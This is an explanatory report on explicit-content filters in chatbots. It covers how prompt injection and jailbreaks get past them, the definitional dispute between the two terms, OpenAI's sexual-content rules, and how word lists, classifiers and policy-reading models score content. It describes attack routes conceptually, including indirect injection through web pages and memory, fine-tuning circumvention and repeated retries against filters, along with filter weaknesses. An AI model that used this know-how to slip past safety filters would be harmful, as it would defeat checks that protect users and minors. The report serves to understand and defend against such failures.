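# Explicit-Content Filters in Chatbots and Their Failure Under Prompt Injection

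## What are content filters, and what is prompt injection?

A content filter in a chatbot is a component, separate from the chatbot's main model, that blocks or flags material the provider's rules forbid, such as nudity and sexual material. The main model is a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Providers also train the model itself to decline forbidden requests, which is called refusal training, and use the filters as a further check. Both can fail, and some users find wording that gets forbidden material past them. Such wording is called a prompt injection or a jailbreak, depending partly on who is using the terms.

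### The path of one request

Suppose a community art centre has a chatbot on its website. The centre is the deployer, meaning it rents an AI model from a provider and builds its own service with it. A visitor asks the chatbot to make a poster for the Thursday life-drawing class with the right time and room. The request is harmless but close to a sensitive subject, since life drawing usually involves a nude model.

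Before the visitor types anything, the centre writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the main model reads ahead of the user's message. It might tell the model to stick to the centre's classes and keep every picture suitable for families, and the provider may have added its own instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and terms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the system prompt as text that may be trusted more than other input. The visitor normally doesn't see the system prompt but controls every word of the user message that follows.

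The application then gathers more text. If it keeps notes from earlier conversations, it may add a note that this visitor prefers large print. It looks up the class timetable to find the time and room, and pastes the relevant page beside the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A separate search system finds documents, and the model receives them with the request.

The centre has less control over these two sources than it appears to. It controls its timetable, but a chatbot that searches the open web reads pages that anyone may have written. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker's ability to alter documents that a model will read "resource control". Stored notes come mostly from the user's conversations, but text from a malicious page can end up there too. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, points out that an injection that reaches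 long-term memory affects every later session that reads from that memory.

The input filter checks the request before the model answers. The provider often supplies this filter and sets its rules, and a deployer can add another. The engineers' setup determines which text the filter receives. If it receives only the visitor's last message, it can't check the timetable page or the stored note. A filter that receives the whole conversation has more context but costs more to run. For the poster, the input filter can check the phrase "life drawing" but not the picture, which doesn't exist yet.

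The main model receives the system prompt, stored note, timetable page and user message as one run of text. The provider controls the model through training. The model is first trained on very large collections of data, then goes through rounds of further training on example answers and human preferences, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as a way to curb harmful outputs. Refusal training belongs to this later stage. Because it changes the model itself, the model can decline a request that the input filter has passed. The art centre cannot change any of this from its website, but it can set the system prompt and perhaps do some extra training if the provider offers it.

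A chatbot that draws also needs an image generator. Some products use one model for both text and images, and others combine two or more. When the generator is separate, the main model typically writes a description of the poster, and the generator draws from that. The centre's instruction about families reaches the generator only if the main model passes it on. A provider can add another filter to check the description before the generator starts drawing.

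The output filter comes last and checks the generated text or image before or while the user sees it. Unlike the input filter, it can inspect the finished poster. When text appears word by word, the filter may have to cut off an answer that the user has already begun to read. Vassilev and colleagues class such detectors, on both input and output, as a supplementary layer of defence. They add that the detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

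The visitor then gets either a poster or a notice that the request was declined. From outside, a block by either filter can look much like a refusal by the model, so testers may know that a request failed without knowing which component stopped it.

### Injection and jailbreak

Suppose another visitor wants a picture that the centre's instructions forbid, and sends a message that leads the model to set those instructions aside. This is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model act against the instructions its provider or deployer set. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a file, a web page or a stored note. With an indirect injection, a third party may have planted the text without the user's knowledge, so someone who asked about the Thursday class could receive a picture they never wanted.

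Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Vassilev and colleagues explain that chatbots have a similar flaw because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. They define prompt injection as an attack that exploits how an application combines untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party.

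OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, defines prompt injection more broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the first entry in its 2025 list of risks to LLM applications, covers any prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways". The prompt need not be malicious, and its text need not be visible to a human reader as long as the model processes it. According to Respan, the 2026 edition also counts images, audio and persistent memory as routes for injection. If an art-centre chatbot accepts uploads, a visitor's photograph could therefore carry an injection as well as contain material that needs filtering.

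A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap heavily but not completely. A visitor who talks the art centre's chatbot into writing a job application has carried out an injection, because the centre told the chatbot to stick to classes. It isn't a jailbreak, since a job application breaks no safety rule. Someone who gets forbidden sexual material out of the bare model, with no system prompt or retrieved pages, has jailbroken it without an injection, because there was no trusted text to override. The visitor who gets the chatbot to produce the forbidden picture both overrides the centre's instruction and breaks the safety rules.

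Some failures fit neither term. A filter may mistakenly score a plain request for forbidden content too low and let it through. Or someone may download a model whose weights (the numbers set during training) are public and retrain it until it stops refusing. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention. It requires control of the model itself, which an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot does not have.

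### The dispute over the two words

Not everyone accepts that a jailbreak can be a kind of injection. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". In the definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he describes prompt injection as a class of attacks on applications built on top of LLMs that work by joining untrusted user input to the developer's trusted prompt. He describes jailbreaking as a class of attacks on the safety filters inside the LLMs themselves. By his test, if nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text, there is no prompt injection.

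OWASP, by contrast, has consistently treated jailbreaking as prompt injection, though its wording has changed. OWASP's *LLM01*, an older version of the 2025 entry, described direct prompt injections as "also known as" jailbreaking. The 2025 entry treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, in which, as Real Python summarises it, the attacker's input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 list in August 2026. According to Respan, the new edition defines jailbreaking slightly more narrowly, as a subset of direct injection.

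NIST has changed its definitions more. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note on an earlier edition of the NIST catalogue, Willison complained that the catalogue misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition introduces the umbrella term "direct prompting attack" for any attack that the main user of a system makes on it through prompts. It defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output, and direct prompt injection as one in which the user's instructions join higher-trust instructions such as the system prompt. By these definitions a jailbreak need not be an injection, which is most of what Willison wanted. The change is incomplete, though, because the catalogue's index still lists "Prompt Injection" under the identifier that the main text gives to direct prompting attacks.

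Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection, until a conversation on X persuaded him that they are distinct problems. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats them as distinct techniques, but acknowledges that each can be used to help with the other.

The choice of definition matters because the two ideas point to different adversaries. In an indirect injection, the user is often the victim, and marking retrieved pages as untrusted helps the model give their instructions less weight. Such marking does nothing against a user who wants the forbidden result and types the request directly. Willison's distinction separates these problems, which helps anyone deciding what to build, but it works less well for classifying incidents. Deployed chatbots commonly have a system prompt, so a single user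 message can both override the deployer's instructions and defeat the model's refusal training. An observer who cannot see the system prompt may be unable to tell which of these happened.

Most of the cases below are direct injections by the user, which many writers would call jailbreaks. The "safety filters" in Willison's definition are inside the LLM and correspond to what this report calls refusal training. A content filter here is a separate component, so a user can get the main model to comply and still receive nothing because the output filter blocks the picture.

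### Counting a filter's mistakes

Many filters give each item a score, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be forbidden, and block items that score above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of forbidden items a filter lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted items it blocks.

The table uses invented counts for one filter at two thresholds. In each row, the filter classifies the same 10,000 requests, of which 200 are forbidden and 9,800 are permitted.

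| Threshold | Forbidden: blocked | Forbidden: let through | Miss rate | Permitted: blocked | Permitted: let through | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 | 50 | 25% | 98 | 9,702 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 190 | 10 | 5% | 490 | 9,310 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 makes the filter catch 40 more forbidden requests but also block 392 more permitted ones. As long as some permitted requests score higher than some forbidden ones, every threshold will miss some forbidden requests or block some permitted ones. A harmless request for a life-drawing poster, for example, may well score high.

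At the lower threshold, the filter blocks 5% of permitted requests and misses 5% of forbidden ones. These equal rates produce many more wrongful blocks than misses because permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by 49 to 1 in this example. Of the 680 requests the filter blocks, 490 (72%) are permitted. A provider that publishes only a miss rate leaves out how often its filter blocks permitted requests, which is the error most of its users would notice.

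When a chatbot has more than one layer of protection, its overall failure rate depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose the main model answers 20% of forbidden requests and the output filter, on average, misses 25% of forbidden answers. If the two fail independently, the user sees forbidden material in response to 5% of forbidden requests (0.20 × 0.25). If the filter misses every forbidden answer the model gives, the figure is 20%. The caution from Vassilev and colleagues about correlated failures applies here, and only a test of the whole chatbot can show where a given product falls between these two cases.

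A miss rate also applies only to the set of requests used to measure it. A 5% miss rate on a fixed list means that one forbidden request in twenty gets through. But a blocked user can try again, and if each try has an independent 5% chance of success, twenty tries give about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Someone who learns from each block should do better. Researchers therefore also run adaptive tests, in which the tester changes the attempt in response to the defence. Even adaptive tests have limits, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

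## What sexual content do chatbot providers forbid and allow?

Whether a nude figure on the life-drawing poster is forbidden depends on the provider's rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its rules in two documents. The usage policies cover what users and deployers may do with the service. The Model Spec describes how the models should behave, including what they should decline.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbid using its services for sexual violence, "non-consensual intimate content" or the sexualisation of anyone under 18, and forbid exposing minors to sexual content. They contain no clause on consensual erotica for adults, so an adult doesn't break these prohibitions by asking ChatGPT for an erotic story. But OpenAI separately bans "circumventing our safeguards", so an adult who defeats a filter to get the story breaks the rules even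 if the story itself doesn't, and OpenAI may withdraw access. The policies also ban "unsolicited safety testing", which covers researchers and anyone else who probes the filters uninvited. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case.

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) applies the term "prohibited" only to sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce. Erotica falls into a less restricted category, "sensitive content". The model should not generate it by default, in text, audio or images, but may do so in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where it is appropriate.

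A chatbot can decline to write explicit content without refusing the whole request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the approved answer is a romantic story without explicit detail. In another, a user asks a factual question about sexual intercourse. The approved answer explains the biology, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

The two categories also differ in who can change the rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order of authority as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a Root rule, which nobody can override in any conversation. The erotica rule is one level down, at System. A deployer such as the art centre writes its standing instructions at Developer level, so it can make its chatbot stricter but cannot lift the default on erotica. OpenAI can lift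 it, so it could permit erotica for some users without changing the Root rules.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec three times since October 2025. Its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions list no change to the erotica rule, though both mention small unlisted edits. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a larger reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them "philosophically and practically similar", but that judgement covers the whole document, so the wording on erotica may have changed.

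The table covers only OpenAI, combining its November 2026 usage policies with its October 2025 Model Spec. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI write their own rules, which may treat erotica or nudity differently.

| Content | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual material involving minors | Never allowed, fictional or real; non-graphic educational discussion is acceptable | Never allowed, whether or not AI generated any part of it |
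| Intimate content about a real person without consent | Forbidden | Forbidden; a separate clause bars using a person's photorealistic likeness without consent where it could confuse authenticity |
| Fictional erotica about adults | Off by default; a non-explicit version is acceptable | Off by default |
| Adult nudity that is not erotic | Not named in the erotica rule | Not named in the erotica rule |
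| Medicine, education, history, news, art | Allowed where sensitive content suits the context | Allowed on the same condition |
| Sensitive material that the user supplies | Translation, summary, correction and similar tasks allowed | The tasks that OpenAI lists are all text tasks |

OpenAI applies the same default to erotic text and erotic images. Other rules treat the two differently because a photorealistic image, unlike text, can pass for a photograph of a real person. Nudity is the least settled category. A life-drawing poster is neither erotica nor gore, and its artistic context counts in its favour, so the model has no clear reason to refuse it under the October 2025 rules. A filter that blocks all nudity would be stricter than the written rule.

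The Model Spec also distinguishes fiction about sexual assault from intimate imagery of a real person. OpenAI puts depictions of non-consensual sexual activity under the same default as erotica, so they may be justified in a serious novel or a news report. Its usage policies make no artistic exception for intimate content made without a real person's consent.

### The planned adult mode

OpenAI has discussed allowing erotica since it first published the Model Spec in May 2024. That version barred models from producing it, but OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such material "in age-appropriate contexts". Some commentators took this as a plan for pornography. A spokesperson told Quartz that the company had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography" and considered deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) unacceptable.

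In February 2025 OpenAI loosened its guidelines on sexual content. The Decoder reported that the revision included plans for a "grown-up mode". Fortune (2025) reported that the new guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts and that OpenAI presented the change as a move away from "AI paternalism". Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quoted a line from the revised text saying that only sexual content involving minors "is considered prohibited", and contrasted it with an earlier ban on all sexual content. The line does not mean that all other sexual content is allowed. In the October 2025 version, which keeps the line, "prohibited" means the one category with no exceptions, and a few paragraphs later OpenAI tells the model not to write erotica by default.

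In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would move to allow adult content. It told Fortune that this was part of its plan to build on the latest Model Spec. But the version of the Spec it published later that month, on 27 October, still prohibited erotica by default. In it, OpenAI said it was still "exploring" how to let developers and users generate erotica in age-appropriate contexts, and that it would strictly prohibit sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

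Over the following year OpenAI published more about teenagers than about adults. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec, under which the model should refuse sexualised roleplay with teenagers. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds safeguards within the ordinary product. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column on a Brazilian news site dated 6 September 2026, OpenAI had repeatedly postponed the adult mode, which had no launch date, and the existing restrictions still applied to users who asked ChatGPT for erotic content. The November 2026 usage policies neither introduce an adult mode nor rule one out.

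The reasons for the delay are uncertain. A Crítica mentions a series of challenges and reports that OpenAI had made the proposal conditional on mechanisms that could verify age and keep minors out. A reasonable guess is that this condition held the project up. Tests of OpenAI's age detection from October 2026 make that more plausible but don't prove it.

### Age, consent and purpose

ChatGPT places a user in the teen experience if the user's stated or verified age is under 18, or if an age-prediction system concludes that the user is probably under 18. The system can draw on the account's age, usage patterns, conversation topics and any age the user mentions. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the system with accounts registered to adults. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that the testers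 sent 982 prompts over a week, with references to middle school, homework, puberty and relying on parents for transport. Some prompts stated outright that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult experience.

The main model evidently processed the age, since it repeated it, but the separate system that decides which safeguards apply did not act on it. For an adult mode this is the worse way to fail, because the account would keep its access to erotica while ChatGPT's replies suggested that it had understood the user's age. The prompts tested age detection, not whether ChatGPT would produce sexual material, and a week of scripted prompts may give the system less evidence than several months of a teenager's use. Still, a stated age of 13 is about as clear as textual evidence gets. Most users never state their age, and a request for a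 love story reads the same from a 16-year-old as from a 40-year-old.

Consent is even harder to detect. Two people could upload identical copies of an intimate photograph, one with the pictured adult's consent and one without. Someone may also have agreed to pose for a photograph but not to have it altered or shared. No classifier can determine these facts from the pixels, however well it recognises nudity. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs the model to assume that users have the rights and permissions for what they supply, since the terms of use forbid violating other people's rights. OpenAI adds that it may take further precautions against misuse at the system level. The assumption is suitable when a user wants a contract summarised, but it doesn't protect the person in an intimate photograph, who needs some other safeguard.

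Many of the remaining cases depend on the purpose of the request. A translator might paste in a chapter of a published novel that contains a sex scene and ask for an English version. The Model Spec allows this if the model adds no new explicit material, because the user already has the text and translating it adds little risk. If another user asks for a similar scene from scratch, for entertainment, the model should by default decline or write a milder version. An explicit scene written from scratch could be nearly identical to the translated one, so an output filter would need the user's original message as well as the finished text to tell which is permitted.

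A user can state a purpose, but the statement may be false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem elsewhere in the Model Spec, in its rule against political persuasion aimed at particular people. It notes that if the model agreed to tailor its arguments to the user, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Users can also falsely claim to be a nurse, a novelist or a museum curator. Rejecting every such claim would fail real nurses, but accepting every claim would let anyone use the contextual exception by lying.

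Allowing some explicit pictures can be harder than banning them all. To enforce a flat ban, a filter only has to judge whether a picture is explicit. That is difficult, but the evidence is in the picture. An adult mode of the kind OpenAI has described would also have to establish that the user is an adult and that the picture doesn't show a real person who never agreed to it. Better image recognition would help to judge explicitness, but the other two questions depend on facts outside the file, which the provider must get from age checks, account records or the people concerned.

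### Three causes of explicit output

When someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot's explicit answer, there are two explanations to rule out before drawing the usual conclusion that the filter failed.

A provider may allow some sexual material. If a museum's chatbot describes an erotic fresco from Pompeii for an exhibition guide, the answer may fit the exceptions for artistic and historical content. Readers who find the rule too loose disagree with the policy, and a better filter would not resolve that disagreement. OpenAI has rewritten the Model Spec several times since May 2024, so the same paragraph of erotica could violate one version and be acceptable in context under a later one. Anyone comparing test results across years has to check each result against the rules in force when the test was run.

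There may also have been no filter at all. A deployer can run a model with public weights without checking the requests or the answers. Even a single company's safeguards vary between its products. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* describes measures that OpenAI introduced in November 2026, under which ChatGPT ends a conversation, shows a warning and sometimes suspends the account when it identifies a request for child sexual abuse material. The measures cover personal accounts on the web and in mobile apps, but not yet voice mode, the desktop apps, the coding tool Codex, or business and education workspaces. Those products may well have content filters, which are separate from warnings and suspensions, but a tester who finds a safeguard in the web version can't assume that the other products have it.

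A response counts as a filter bypass only if the provider's rules forbid the material, a filter was checking for it, and the prompt caused the filter to let it through. A jailbreak of a product without a filter is therefore not a bypass, and neither is a filter's failure to catch forbidden material after a plain request.

Each explanation calls for a different fix. A provider has to rewrite its rules if they permit material it doesn't want, and add a filter if the product has none. Only a bypass gives it reason to redesign an existing filter. The distinction matters for claims about any product, including xAI's chatbot Grok, whose 2026 record is covered with the tests of deployed chatbots. A tester can partly distinguish these cases by first sending the request in plain words, with the same account and settings. If the chatbot produces the material, a more elaborate prompt that then gets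 the same result doesn't show a bypass.

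## How do filters decide what is explicit?

Some content filters search for particular words. Others score content using patterns learned from examples, and newer ones use a language model to check whether content breaks written rules. A provider can use several of these methods in one product, as OpenAI does.

### Word lists

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words and phrases chosen by the provider. A program searches each message for these entries and blocks the message if it finds one. The program usually converts the message to a standard form first, such as lower-case letters, so that "Nude" and "nude" count as the same word. The filter produces no score, so it has no threshold to adjust, and the provider can make it stricter only by adding entries.

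Word lists are fast and take little compute, and an engineer can see which entry caused a block. They work well for terms with hardly any innocent use, but badly when the meaning depends on the surrounding words. A list that contains "nude" would block an art centre's description of its life-drawing class, and it might miss an erotic scene written in ordinary vocabulary.

Providers still use blocklists. In an overview of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) listed them among its guardrails, along with reasoning models and hash-matching, which is roughly a word list for pictures. A program computes a short code from an image file and looks it up among the codes of images that people have already identified. OpenAI uses hash-matching to recognise known child sexual abuse material, and a separate classifier for images that nobody has catalogued. Hash-matching can't recognise a picture that a chatbot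 has just made, because nobody has had a chance to add its code to the list.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of a list. People label many texts as sexual or not sexual, and a training program adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier can then score unlabelled texts.

The filter scores text in two stages. A neural network first turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content. A final layer then multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The total is z = w·x + b, where x is the text's vector, w the weights and b the constant, and the score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

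Suppose the vector has only two numbers, and training produced the formula z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. The table gives invented vectors for three requests.

| Request | Vector | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster for a life-drawing class | (0.6, 0.9) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Question about contraception | (1.0, 1.2) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Request for an erotic scene | (1.5, 0.2) | 3.1 | 0.96 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks only the erotic scene, while at 0.3 it also blocks the contraception question. In this toy example, the first number rises with talk of bodies and sex. The second rises with educational or artistic context and lowers the score. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most with no meaning a person could name, so an engineer who wants to know why a real classifier blocked something can't look up the responsible entry as they could with a word list.

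A classifier that covers several categories repeats the final stage for each one, with different weights. The same text can score 0.9 for sexual content and 0.1 for violence, and the provider can set a separate threshold for each.

OpenAI's moderation classifier, a well-known early example, scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov et al., 2022) describes how the company built it. The labelling rules separated erotic text from non-erotic or contextualised sexual content, such as sex education, and were meant to teach the classifier to distinguish a text's topic from how the text treats it. Forbidden material is rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample contains few useful examples. The team therefore used the current classifier to pick out likely violations and uncertain cases,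 sent them to human labellers, and trained the next version on the results.

These scores express how likely a text is to belong to a category. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service that deployers can add to their own products, instead reports how severe the content is. It rates text on a scale from 0 to 7, or in a coarser version with the levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the deployer chooses the level at which to block. A classifier might give a passage about a passionate kiss a 99% probability of having sexual content, and a filter that used only this number would treat the passage like pornography. A severity scale can rate the kiss low and pornography high, so a children's library and a publisher of romance novels can use the same service with different settings. The levels only rank texts by severity, so a text at level 6 isn't three times as explicit as one at level 2.

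### Language models that read the rules

A trained classifier learns its provider's rules from labelled examples. If the provider decides to allow artistic nudity, people must relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. A language model can instead be given the rules as text, in a prompt that contains the written policy, the item to be judged and an instruction to return a verdict. An art centre could write a policy that permits unclothed figures in drawing classes and forbids depictions of sexual activity, and the verdicts would change as soon as it edited the text.

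Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, combines the two approaches. It is a language model trained to classify text and images against a list of hazard categories, including sexual content. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the category's code. The list of categories is part of the prompt, so a deployer can leave one out. Engineers can also compare the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" with a threshold.

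OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes further in letting deployers write their own rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes two freely available models that apply whatever policy the developer supplies at the time of use. They can classify a user's message, the chatbot's answer or the whole chat. OpenAI first built the approach for internal use and developed the public models with partners that included the chat platform Discord. The models also write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, which helps developers notice ambiguities in a policy. This reasoning is itself generated text, so it may omit what actually determined the verdict.

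The flexibility is only useful if the model applies the rule in its prompt. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, using four general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that a model might judge how harmful a text is overall and give the same verdict whatever the rule. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this, because they merge many rules into a single label of safe or unsafe.

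The researchers wrote three separate rules. Under the appearance rule, a text is unsafe if crude or offensive language dominates it. Under the intention rule, a text is unsafe if the writer's own attitude is harmful, which excludes quotation, criticism and neutral reporting. Under the demonstration rule, a text is unsafe if it gives concrete methods or details that a reader could imitate. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text on six features without seeing the rules, and fixed formulas turned those scores into the correct label under each rule.

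On one collection of texts about sexual content, drugs, self-harm and other sensitive subjects, all four models caught at least 89% of those that were unsafe by appearance. Under the intention rule, GPT-5.2 caught only 38% of the unsafe texts and Gemini 30%, yet their accuracy was 92% and 93%. Accuracy counts all correct verdicts, so when few texts break a rule, a model can score well by calling nearly everything safe. The two smaller models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each caught 67%, but their accuracy was only 75% and 72%.

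Zhang and colleagues also found that models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language as unsafe. On the dataset that OpenAI's researchers had published with their moderation classifier, GPT-5.2 caught 97% of unsafe texts when all categories were merged, but it classified only 76% of all texts correctly. At least 21 of every 24 errors were therefore false alarms, because misses made up at most 3% of all texts.

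These results matter for sexual content because much of a provider's policy concerns context. A quoted passage in a court report and a newly written erotic scene may use the same words, and a model that reacts to the words will treat them alike. The size of the problem is uncertain, however. The labels came from formulas that agreed with OpenAI's original labels in 86% of cases for appearance, 75% for intention and 70% for demonstration, so some apparent errors may be due to disputable labels. The results also combine sexual content with other subjects, so they can't provide a miss rate for erotica alone.

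### From pictures to vectors

Image filters have the same problem, with pixels instead of words. One solution is the safety checker released with Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights from 2022. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions to turn both into vectors. CLIP places a picture and a fitting description close together, so the vector for a photograph of a dog points in nearly the same direction as the vector for "a photograph of a dog".

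The checker stored a set of vectors for forbidden concepts. When the generator finished a picture, the checker turned it into a vector and measured how closely it pointed in the direction of each stored vector. The measure was cosine similarity:

s = (a·b)/(|a||b|)

Here a is the picture's vector and b is the concept's vector. The top of the fraction, a·b, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

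Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the stored concept is b = (3, 4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5. The threshold is 0.95, and the pictures and their vectors are again invented.

| Picture | a | a·b | Length of a | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with only a time and a room | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | Pass |
| Charcoal drawing of a nude model | (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 | Block |
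| Explicit photograph | (5, 12) | 63 | 13 | 63/65 ≈ 0.97 | Block |

Doubling the drawing's vector to (8, 6) doesn't change its score, because the top and bottom of the fraction both double, so the score depends only on the vector's direction. The filter blocks the charcoal drawing because its vector points in almost the same direction as the stored concept. Raising the threshold to 0.965 would let the drawing through and still block the photograph, but both scores would then be within 0.005 of the threshold, and a small change to either picture could reverse its result.

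The real checker used vectors of 768 numbers and compared each picture with 17 main concepts. Each concept had its own threshold, around 0.2, because CLIP's cosine similarities between pictures and concepts are much lower than in the example. A single match blocked the picture. A match with any of three further concepts made the other thresholds slightly stricter. The developers published the stored vectors without the words behind them, so users could not tell which concepts the filter covered. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando et al., 2022) worked out the vectors' likely meanings and found that the filter targeted sexual content but ignored violence.

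Each stored concept is a single direction, and a rule with an exception, such as "nude, unless the picture is for an anatomy lesson", has no obvious direction. More recent image filters learn their boundary from labelled pictures or take a written policy as input. Google's ShieldGemma 2, from 2025, does both. It receives an image and a policy on sexually explicit, dangerous or violent content, and returns the probability that the image violates the policy. The deployer compares that probability with a threshold. Google built ShieldGemma 2 on Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, so it can respond to how the parts of a picture relate as well as to the picture's overall resemblance to a concept.

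### Real people and apparent age

A nudity check doesn't establish whether the person in a picture is real or an adult. The separate checks for those facts are weaker.

Filters can detect a real person by looking for names in the request or by comparing faces. To compare faces, software turns a face into a vector and measures its similarity to the stored vectors of known people, much as the Stable Diffusion checker compared pictures with concepts. This can protect a film star whose face is in the collection, but not a private person whose face isn't. Protecting everyone this way would require a biometric record of everyone. Even a perfect match would not establish whether the person had consented.

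Uploaded photographs call for a different approach because they may show real people. A holiday photograph is harmless by itself, and so are many requests to change clothing, depending on the photograph and the change. Two filters that examined the photograph and the prompt separately could therefore both miss a malicious request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the version released in September 2026, lists a combined analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt, meant to catch malicious edits.

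An age check estimates how old a person looks, using a model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. Suppose its estimates are commonly wrong by up to four years in either direction. A provider that set its limit at an estimated 18 would misjudge many people near that age, so it might set the limit at 22 or higher and accept that it will turn away some young adults. A generated person has no date of birth, so nobody can settle a dispute about an estimate by checking a document. The provider has to decide how old a figure must look, and the people who label the test pictures may disagree about how old one looks.

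### When the filter acts

Chatbots usually show text as the model writes it, so an output filter may flag words after the user has read them. Suppose the chatbot shows 20 words a second, and the filter checks the answer after every 60 words and takes half a second for each check. The first result arrives after three and a half seconds, when 70 words are on the screen. If the explicit part began at the tenth word, the user has been shown about 60 words of it. The application can then erase the answer, but the user may have already copied it.

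The provider can avoid this by holding each block of text until the filter has approved it. In the example, the user would then wait three and a half seconds for the first word. Smaller blocks shorten the wait but give the filter less context. For example, a sentence about two people undressing might begin a love scene or a visit to a doctor. A filter can reread everything so far at each check, which restores the earlier context but takes more computing, and it still can't use sentences the model hasn't written yet.

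Images are easier than streamed text to hold back for checking, because people are used to waiting several seconds for a picture and a check at the end adds little to that. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a check on the finished picture before the user sees it. A product that showed rough previews during generation would have to check those too, or users could see explicit content before the filter blocked it, as can happen with streamed text.

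OpenAI released its current image model, announced in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), on 4 November 2026. The model can make short GIF animations. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, OpenAI acknowledges that every frame of an animation can be acceptable while the movement or the order of the frames breaks the rules. The company added safeguards for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but conceded that such violations remain hard to detect. A filter that scores frames one at a time cannot detect them, however low its threshold.

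### OpenAI's image safeguards

According to the system card for Images 2.5, a language model compares requests with OpenAI's policy before they reach the image generator. If a user uploads a sketch from a life-drawing class and asks for a finished poster, the generator never receives the request if the language model finds a violation. OpenAI calls these decisions "upstream refusals", but the language model is an input filter because it is separate from the generator.

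If the request passes, a second model examines all the text and images before they reach the generator. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and says it trained the model to reason about content policies and the intent of a prompt. It can stop the generation because of the sketch, the wording or the combination. Once the generator has drawn the poster, the same model examines the result and releases or blocks it. The card for version 2.0 described the first check as a set of text classifiers, so OpenAI appears to have replaced or supplemented them with a language model that reads the policy.

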